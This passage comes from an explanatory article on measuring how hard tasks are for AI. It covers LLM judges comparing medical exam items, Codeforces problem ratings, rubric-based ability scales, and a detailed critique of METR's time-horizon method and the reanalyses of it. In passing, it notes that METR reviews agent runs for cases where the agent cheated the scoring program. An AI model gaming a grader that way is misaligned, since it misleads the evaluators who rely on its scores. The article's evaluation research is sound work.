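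To test robustness, Ballon and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random. The correlation with the original scores fell by less than 6%, a smaller loss than when they corrupted the models' difficulty labels or their right and wrong answers to the same degree. But correlation does not depend on the size of the unit. In the four-task example, reversing 10% of verdicts would cut the share who call D harder than C from 88% to 80%, and the distance between them from 2.0 to 1.4. Random reversals also don't test the effect of consistent errors, such as a habit of calling the longer problem harder.

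Ranking questions by their difficulty for real examinees is a harder test. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had six models with downloadable weights compare the difficulty of questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. The models compared each question with about 40 others and saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how well the rankings from the best model, the worst model and one in between correlated with the questions' difficulty for examinees.

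| Judge | USMLE, pairs | USMLE, ratings | PANCE, pairs | PANCE, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The "ratings" columns come from asking each model to place single questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparisons did better in 11 of the 12 cases. To rate a single question, a model has to know how able the examinees are, which it doesn't need to know to compare two questions. Single ratings can be badly wrong. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o rated 1,825 problems one at a time as easy, medium or hard and was right 38% of the time. It called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy.

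However, the choice of judge mattered more than the method. A single rating per question from Claude Opus 5, a stronger commercial model, reached correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 on the questions that Xiong and colleagues held back for testing. This was about as good as their best combination of comparisons, exam answers and features such as question length. More comparisons did not make up for a weak judge. Most models came within 5% of their final correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per question, and Gemma 3 stayed near 0.06 on the PANCE however many comparisons it made.

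These correlations are far below the 0.80 for Omni-Math, probably because the medical questions span a narrower range of difficulty. Omni-Math runs from fairly simple competition problems to the hardest olympiads. Medical examiners write all their questions to the same guidelines, for candidates with similar training, so the questions in many pairs are about equally hard. Even Gemma 4 identified the harder question in only 64% of pairs, but it was right more than 80% of the time when the gap in difficulty was largest.

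### Replacing the judge

Ballon and colleagues call their method independent of the judging model because scores from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were strongly correlated. On a separate set of 50 of Omni-Math's easiest problems and 50 of its hardest, the two groups' averages differed by 6.12 units with o3 as the judge and 5.61 with Gemini. So two judges can rank problems similarly and still produce units of somewhat different size.

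The size of the unit varies even more between fits that use the same judge. In the fit of all 1,876 algebra problems, the scores span about two units, far less than the 6.12 units between the averages in the smaller set. Ballon and colleagues note that the number of comparisons affects the spread. Distances between scores can therefore be compared only within a single fit.

Xiong and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against treating judges as interchangeable. All six models judged the same pairs, and replacing Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 would have removed almost all relation between the judgments and the PANCE examinees' results. A consistency check would not have revealed the problem. Gemma 3 gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of PANCE pairs but was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

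Evaluators can detect such a change by having every new judge compare the same set of anchor pairs. Here are two possible replacements for the judges in the four-task example.

| Anchor pair | Old judges | Sharper judge | Judge with a different view of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B harder than A | 73% | 82% | 73% |
| C harder than B | 60% | 65% | 35% |
| D harder than C | 88% | 95% | 95% |

The sharper judge's distances are 1.5, 0.6 and 2.9, each about 1.5 times the old one. Dividing them by 1.5 restores the old unit, apart from rounding. The other judge ranks finding a memory leak as easier than sorting a list, and no change of unit can reconcile that with the old scale. If only a few anchors change order like this, evaluators can drop them. If many do, the new judge is measuring something else and needs a new scale.

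The check needs many anchor pairs. With 100 verdicts from each judge, a difference between 73% and 82% could easily be chance, whereas with 400 it would be about three standard errors. Asking a language model about the same pair 400 times won't help much if it nearly always gives the same answer, so the verdicts have to come from many pairs that are about equally far apart in difficulty. Pairs on which every judge agrees don't help measure the unit.

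Anchor pairs can show that two judges differ, but not which one is right. The judges may also make the same mistake, particularly if their training text was similar. Some of the anchors should therefore be tasks whose difficulty for people is already known from exam or contest results.

### Codeforces problem ratings

Contest results can also supply the whole difficulty scale. Codeforces, a programming contest website, gives contestants ratings much like those in chess and rates problems on the same scale. A post on Codeforces explains that contestants should have a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as theirs. If ten contestants rated 2,000 attempt a problem and five solve it, its rating is 2,000. If seven solve it, its rating is about 1,853, because odds of 7 to 3 correspond to a gap of about 147 points in Elo's formula.

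Nobody has to guess how hard the problem is, but its rating shifts if the contestants' ratings drift relative to their skill. Suppose all the contestants improve equally over five years, so their ratings stay at 2,000, as chess players' ratings would. Three of the ten now fail to solve a new problem exactly as hard as the old one, instead of five, so it is rated 1,852 instead of 2,000. Inflation has the opposite effect. If contestants' ratings rise by 100 points without any gain in skill, new problems are rated 100 points higher than equally hard old ones.

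An evaluator could detect either kind of drift by testing an AI model with fixed weights on problems from different years. If the model solves 50% of the problems rated 2,000 from 2021 but only 35% of those from 2026, the newer problems are probably harder at the same rating. The evaluator would first have to rule out that the model saw solutions to the older problems during training.

A problem's rating also depends on who attempted it. *Setting problem difficulties*, a complaint by a Codeforces user, describes a problem rated 2,600 from a round meant for weaker contestants. Strong contestants who entered unofficially, with ratings around 2,600, solved the whole set in about an hour. By Elo's formula, a contestant rated 1,400 should solve a 2,600-rated problem about once in a thousand attempts, so a rating based on such contestants is calculated from very few successes. The rating may also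 be too high because many of them ran out of time before reaching the last problem.

### Written levels of difficulty

An evaluator can avoid comparisons by writing a rubric that defines each level of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 of these rubrics for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs.

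Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level, so nearly everyone can answer one at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that someone has moved may be level 4 on the rubric for understanding other minds but level 0 on the rubric for arithmetic.

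GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers graded a sample of 900 questions, and the match between their consensus levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time when no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

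The main test was whether the levels predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model on the 18 levels plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a predictor that used numerical summaries of the words. The scores below give the chance that a predictor rates a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

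| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The rubrics' advantage is largest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a scale with a stable meaning should help most. Some of it comes from atypicality, volume and guessability, which are not ability scales. In the supplement to the 2026 version of the study, Zhou and colleagues report that these three scales alone score 0.64 on new benchmarks, while the other 16 alone score 0.73.

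Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute because a question's level does not depend on which models take the test. The claim holds in this respect, since adding a stronger model changes no question's level and no other model's ability. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a new model can shift every model's rating. The mix of questions also has little effect on measured ability. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly, and repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would bring that below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

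The ability estimates are less reliable for the strongest models. The questions include very few at 5+, and OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, answered 84% of them correctly. Its success rate was still well above zero at level 5, so its ability on some scales lies beyond the levels the questions cover. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed every model would fail at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight. A different assumption would change the estimates for the strongest models most. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which would apply only to questions already graded 5+ and so leave the lower levels unchanged.

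The levels can also drift for reasons unrelated to the models being tested. Atypicality falls once a question circulates online. The share of people who can answer a question depends on which people are counted and what their schools teach. Replacing GPT-4o as the grader could also change the levels, even though the rubrics' wording stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues tried two other models as graders, and the 900 questions that people have graded could be used to check any later replacement.

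Zhou and colleagues also describe the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. Their own rule of thumb gives this little support, because one person in 100 succeeds at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6, a thousandfold difference. The levels give a usable order and perhaps roughly equal steps, but "twice as demanding" depends on where the researchers chose to put zero.

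## METR's time horizon: difficulty in human working time

Zhou and colleagues' rubric levels depend on a rule of thumb about how many people could answer a question. METR instead pays people to do its tasks and times them, then runs AI models on the same tasks to estimate the models' time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR announced the method, reported that experts' times strongly predicted which tasks models could do.

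### Timing the people

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result, and none requires inside knowledge of a particular company. The task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 66 very short tasks, 157 from the HCAST collection and five AI research problems from the RE-Bench collection. The shortest task takes a person about a second and the longest takes more than 20 hours.

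To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two Berkeley statisticians.

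METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful ones. If two people need 30 minutes and 2 hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. In a geometric mean, taking twice as long and taking half as long cancel out, so one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average.

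METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that such estimates are more common for long tasks than for short ones. The upper end of the scale is therefore based less on measured times.

### From repeated runs to a curve

An AI model needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and then starts six independent runs on each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Because METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model, a time horizon measures the model together with its scaffold, and a better scaffold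 could lengthen the horizon.

METR then fits a logistic curve for each model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time in minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the log2 term is the number of doublings from one minute to the task's human time. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b. With a = 6 and b = 1, the curve gives these predictions.

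| Human time | Log2 of minutes | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −2 | 12% |

This model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes, and log2 of 64 is 6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore the time whose log2 is 6 − 1.39 = 4.61, which is just under 25 minutes.

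The 99% horizon is under 3 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon depends on the slope as well as the 50% horizon. With a = 3 and b = 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 64 minutes, but the 80% horizon drops to about 9 minutes. GPT-5's curve was nearly that flat. Figures that tdko posted in 2025 put its horizons on METR's first suite at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. A model that improves only on very hard tasks gets a flatter curve, which can shorten its 80% horizon even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

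Many tasks resemble one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without the weights, a model that happened to be good at one kind of puzzle could get a much longer time horizon as a result.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

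A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having a 50% chance at each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If the runs were independent and METR's curves were right, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they had the same result in 83%.

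How much a second attempt helps an agent depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. If a model has an even chance on every task and its attempts are independent, a second attempt raises its success rate from 50% to 75%. If it always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has an even chance on the rest, its success rate also starts at 50%, but a second attempt raises it only to 58%.

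A horizon also applies only to the kinds of work in the suite. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a two-hour horizon in software may therefore have a horizon of about a minute in another occupation.

### Models outgrow the suite

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their METR colleagues (2025) used the first suite, which had 170 tasks, to estimate the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a year later, METR put the same model's horizon on the same suite at about 55 minutes for a 50% success rate and 20 minutes for an 80% success rate.

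During 2025, the best models' horizons passed one hour and then two. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, so those few largely decided the results. The topics were also public, so a company could train its model for them, even by accident. One commenter replied that the growth trend also rested on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it gives little support to any single model's score.

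The suite was small because it was expensive to build. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* by abstractapplic (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that the researchers had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars. By then METR had spent more than $150,000.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so measuring stronger models required longer ones. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The two versions share 155 tasks, but school testers would count the 53 changed tasks as new, leaving only 102 that could serve as anchor tasks.

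METR could also link the versions by running old models on the new suite. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in the public data for version 1.1. Only 1,707 of them also appear in the earlier release, so METR apparently tested the models again.

The time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed when METR revised its method, but that stability proves little. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's creators, gives the value before version 1.1, which was 4 hours 50 minutes. After the change of suite and the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, METR's figure was 4 hours 53 minutes. The new suite had probably raised it by about as much as the correction lowered it.

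Estimates of the doubling time changed more, mainly because people measured different periods. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on version 1.1, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year for recent models, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. Some news reports in November 2026 gave four months as the finding of the original chart, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months. Four months is closer to the pace of later models.

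### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

By February 2026, the best model was close to the limit of what version 1.1 could measure. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours and only 19 over 8 hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Because the suite has so few long tasks, the 95% interval around the model's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

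METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling, with replacement, the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve to each sample. A sample with few of the long tasks that the model failed can produce a very long horizon. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending a curve beyond METR's data.

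The March correction concerned regularisation, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit away from extreme values. METR's fit had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For example, a model might succeed at 88% of two-hour tasks, a log-odds of 2, with hardly any longer tasks to test it on. If the log-odds fall by 1 with each doubling of human time, the curve reaches 50% after two doublings, so the horizon is 8 hours. If they fall by only 0.8, it takes two and a half doublings, and the horizon becomes 11.3 hours.

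Removing the penalty therefore shortened the strongest models' horizons and tended to lengthen those of weak models. Opus 4.6's horizon was at most about 15 hours before the correction, since a 20% cut from 15 hours leaves 12.

Failures on very short tasks can also raise the estimated 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so it flattens to fit the data when a model fails some of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

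The same note tried several other choices, and the table gives some of the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6.

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for random errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

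About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Most models' 50% horizons change by 5–10% when METR leaves out the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's drops by 40%. Four RE-Bench problems account for nearly all of that drop. Opus 4.5's success rates on them were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 solved three in every run and the fourth in 86% of runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. A real improvement on four similar problems can evidently add almost five hours to a model's horizon.

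METR also fitted curves of other shapes, which generally gave Opus 4.6 a shorter 50% horizon. The fit that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting used one slope for all the models and gave a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better than METR's published method on 11 of 12 measures. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The published interval is wide enough to include the estimates from all these alternatives.

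In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite.

### Tasks that take weeks, and a capability index

Cotra had predicted in March that METR would struggle to write software tasks long enough to keep up with AI agents, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra also doubted that working time means the same thing for very long tasks as for short ones. Debugging a failing test is a job for one person, because each step depends on the last. A project that would take one person a month is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller jobs. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, if other agents can plan and divide the work.

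One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need to finish a task. If a project would take one person 12 weeks but a team could finish it in 4, it would count as 4 weeks long. This would remove some of the length that comes only from the quantity of work, but it would be even harder to measure because METR would have to hire teams.

METR published its new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

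The human times for the new suite are mostly estimates. METR's March note compared earlier estimates with the times that people later achieved, and found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time. A task that METR puts at 40 hours could therefore take 10 hours or 160. Random errors partly cancel over many tasks, but consistently overestimating long projects would lengthen every horizon in that range. The comparison also covered only tasks short enough for someone to finish, so it may not apply to work lasting several weeks.

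Changing the suite again also makes it risky to compare new figures with old ones. A 40-hour working week is more than three times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, but some of that increase could come from the new tasks and their estimated times. Running Opus 4.6 on the new tasks with the tools it had in February would help to show how much.

Kinniment and colleagues also present a capability index, the MCI, and describe its statistical method separately from the checks on the time horizon. An index gives each model a score rather than a length of human work. Item response theory can produce such a score without human times, so errors in those times need not affect it.

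Nguyen and Fithian calculated a score of this general kind from the version 1.1 data, although they still used human times to help estimate the tasks' difficulty. After they rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. An index can therefore track the same progress, and it can keep doing so when nobody knows how long the hardest tasks take. But a score can't be read as a number of hours, and METR would have to keep its scale consistent whenever the task suite changed.

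### Errors in the human times

Even measured times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimated, because a task can be in that group either because it is long or because an error made it seem long. This probably inflates the strongest models' 50% horizons.

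METR tested this in two ways. First, it counted every task over 8 hours as exactly 8 hours, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Second, it added extra random errors to the human times, measured how far the horizon rose, and worked backwards to estimate the horizon without any errors. This produced the adjusted figures for Opus 4.6 in the table above. METR puts little weight on the exact numbers, because adding errors sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

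There is less agreement about the 80% horizon. METR thinks random errors in human times make its published figures too short, perhaps by around 20%, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long. It also found that four growth curves fit the version 1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 accounted for the uncertainty in human times when estimating both the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. An error shared by all the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

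The doubling time is more stable because an error shared by all tasks cancels out. If horizons rise from 1 hour to 4 in eight months, they double twice, once every four months. If every human time should have been 2.3 times longer, the horizons become 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which is still two doublings.

An error that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best contractors, whose fast times would make those tasks look too short. If the 4-hour tasks would take an ordinary contractor 8 hours while the 1-hour tasks are correct, horizons rose from 1 hour to 8 hours in eight months, which is three doublings, or one every 2.7 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

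METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates human time, which biases the estimates downward. If two of four contractors finish a task in 2 and 3 hours and the other two give up after 6, METR's method gives a human time of about 2.4 hours. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR's correction for overestimated long tasks moves horizons in the opposite direction, and nobody has shown that the two biases are the same size.

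### Whose hours, and which work

The contractors start each task without prior context. Someone who has maintained a program for years may fix in 20 minutes a bug that takes a newcomer 2 hours, so a model with a 2-hour horizon may only be able to do tasks that take the maintainer 20 minutes. METR acknowledges that its human times are probably too long for experts working in their usual jobs, and advises people to think of a 2-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in 2 hours.

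That reply makes the unit clearer, but it does not tell an employer how to convert a horizon into the hours its own staff would need. Familiarity must speed people up far more on an old, badly documented program than on a self-contained puzzle, so an employer cannot divide every horizon by the same number, such as six.

METR says that the contractors who did software tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. If many of the long tasks are machine learning tasks, less experienced people may have made them look too long, which is the reverse of the bias that ErnestScribbler suspects. A change in recruitment between suites could also change how many hours the same task takes, because different people would be doing it. METR could check this by giving some of the old tasks to new contractors who haven't done them before, since a second attempt would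 be faster.

Nathan Witkin argues more broadly, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are too unlike real work for the chart to support the conclusions people draw from it, and that even the much lower 80% figures are easy to read too much into. METR largely agrees about the tasks. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

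METR's main defence is that horizons have grown exponentially in other fields too. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that those results are not independent evidence, because many of the human times they rely on are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models hard for all of these tests.

Witkin is right that several measures with the same faults do not confirm one another. The objection most weakens claims about the level of ability, which METR itself limits to a narrow kind of work. The growth rate could still apply to messier work. For example, if a model's horizon on real projects were always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, both would double at the same speed. But companies can train models most easily on work that a program can check, which is a reason to expect that fraction to shrink.

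In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at the design task, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to tell yet whether models' ability on them is growing as fast as the time horizon.

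## Whether human time and difficulty for AI match

In fitting its curves, METR assumes that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for AI, and that each doubling of human time lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Researchers can check this by estimating each task's difficulty from AI results alone and comparing the estimates with human times.

### Predicting human times from AI results

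*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the 170 tasks in METR's first suite, then used the result to predict how long people would need for tasks that METR had never timed.

They started with a table of which models had succeeded at which tasks. Besides METR's tasks, it covers SWE-bench Verified (500 problems from real software projects), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) and GDPval. The table has results for only 51% of possible model-task pairs, but randomly deleting half of those results barely changed how the tasks ranked by estimated difficulty.

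Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter version of item response theory to this table without using human times, giving each task a discrimination as well as a difficulty. They then fitted a straight line relating the difficulties of METR's tasks to the logarithms of their human times. The line accounts for 81% of the variation in log human time (R-squared = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 takes a person 10 minutes, one of difficulty 1 should take about 23 minutes and one of difficulty 3 about 115.

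The line converts a task's difficulty into a predicted human time, so AI results alone are enough to estimate how long a new task would take a person. It also gives each model a 50% time horizon, which is the predicted human time for a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. On this measure, the best models' horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. Each doubling of human time corresponds to 0.85 units of difficulty, so the best models' ability rose by about 0.85 units every six months.

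The two methods agree less well on the length of the time horizon. Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 highest and put the best model's horizon at roughly two hours, while METR puts Opus 4.5's at nearly five hours. Liu and colleagues' results for Opus 4.5 came only from SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests on other tasks

The strictest test used Cybench, whose puzzles come from competitions that recorded how long the first successful solution took. Liu and colleagues left out puzzles that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for them would be unreliable. For the rest, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the actual time, but the R-squared was only 0.45. This can happen if most of the puzzles took people similar amounts of time, because predictions close to the typical time would nearly always be within a factor of two, even if they didn't reliably show which puzzles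 took longer.

The predictions were still better than the alternatives. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated the times from the puzzles' descriptions, they got the order broadly right but their estimates were too long. A simpler calculation, based on the share of models that solved each puzzle, gave times that were far too short.

SWE-bench Verified provides only broad time bands, such as 15 minutes to 1 hour, for checking the predictions. The predicted times rose from band to band and matched the bands better than the alternatives did. However, the bands are estimates for an engineer who already knows the program, while METR timed people who were new to the work. An accurate conversion of METR's times should therefore give longer times than the bands, so a close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

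The GDPval predictions are harder to believe. The most common are between 4 and 15 minutes, for tasks that include writing legal briefs and engineering plans. Gemini 3 Pro judged these results without seeing a professional's version, and it may have been too lenient. Language models may also be unusually good at producing documents that take people a long time. Either would make the tasks look easy, so the line would predict a short human time.

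Faulty tasks can cause the opposite error. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) discusses a SWE-bench task that an OpenAI audit had flagged for missing information. AI agents solved it only 9% of the time. Liu and colleagues' method would assign such a task a long human time, although a person with complete instructions might finish it quickly.

### Whether the method assumes its result

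Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. They suppose that AI capability grows exponentially, so ability, which is on a logarithmic scale, rises by the same amount each year. METR found that time horizons also grow exponentially, so their logarithms rise steadily too. Ability must then rise in a straight line with log horizon. Since task difficulty is on the same scale as ability, Liu and colleagues conclude that it should rise in a straight line with log human time.

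This reasoning is partly circular, because METR calculated those horizons with curves that assume a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the log of human time. It also concerns only how the best models change over time, so it gives no reason to expect individual tasks to lie close to that line.

The fitted line does not depend on this argument. The difficulties come only from successes and failures, so they could have been unrelated to human time on METR's tasks, and the strong correlation is an empirical finding. The six-month doubling time depends more on METR, because the conversion into hours uses METR's human times. If METR overestimated how long its longest tasks take humans, that error would affect the doubling time.

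A high R-squared also does not prove that the relationship is linear throughout. METR's tasks range from about a second to many hours, and a line fitted over such a wide range can fit well overall but badly in the middle.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found a bend of this kind in METR's later data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log human time in METR's equation with a curve, f:

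log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log human time)

The curve can bend or level off but can't turn downwards, so longer tasks are never easier on average. All 26 models share the same curve. METR had earlier tried a separate curve for each model, but these did no better than straight lines.

A flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to draw it better than a line does, so Nguyen and Fithian scored their predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. They kept each family within one group because fitting the curve to near-copies of the tasks being predicted could have made the test too easy.

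The shared curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, though the results for most individual models are too noisy to show a clear difference.

The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a 20-minute task in METR's suite is therefore barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. This means that two tenfold gains in time horizon can represent very different improvements. For example, if difficulty rises by 0.3 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2.3 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours, the second tenfold gain is a much larger improvement than the first.

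| Change in horizon | Gain in ability | Success at the old horizon | Success at the new horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.3 | 50% to 57% | 43% to 50% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 2.3 | 50% to 91% | 9% to 50% |

The model in the top row has improved slightly, and the one in the bottom row has gone from usually failing 5-hour tasks to completing half of them. Both gains are the same height on METR's chart because its axis is logarithmic.

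The flat stretch matters mostly for measuring past AI progress. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so models from that period are the most affected. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions.

Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores match METR's horizons more closely (with an R-squared of 0.996) than the horizons from their own curve do. This is probably because a model's ability estimate depends on its results on tasks of every length, so one flat stretch in the curve has little effect on it. The horizons from METR's straight-line method may therefore be measures of ability expressed in minutes.

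How difficulty for AI changes with human time is unknown for tasks longer than a day. If METR's new tasks, which take people a week or more, happen to be about as hard for AI as one-day tasks, horizons could rise sharply after a small improvement in AI, and a straight-line fit would not show this.

### Conditions for an outside anchor

Human time is one of many quantities that evaluators could use to give an ability scale a meaning outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian set out five conditions for any such anchor:

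- The tasks represent the work that people want to know about.
- One ability per model and one difficulty per task are enough to predict the results well.
- The outside quantity means the same thing for every task, reflects something people care about, and is measured well.
- The quantity predicts how difficult the tasks are for AI.
- Equal steps in the quantity correspond to equal steps in difficulty, or evaluators can correct for the differences.

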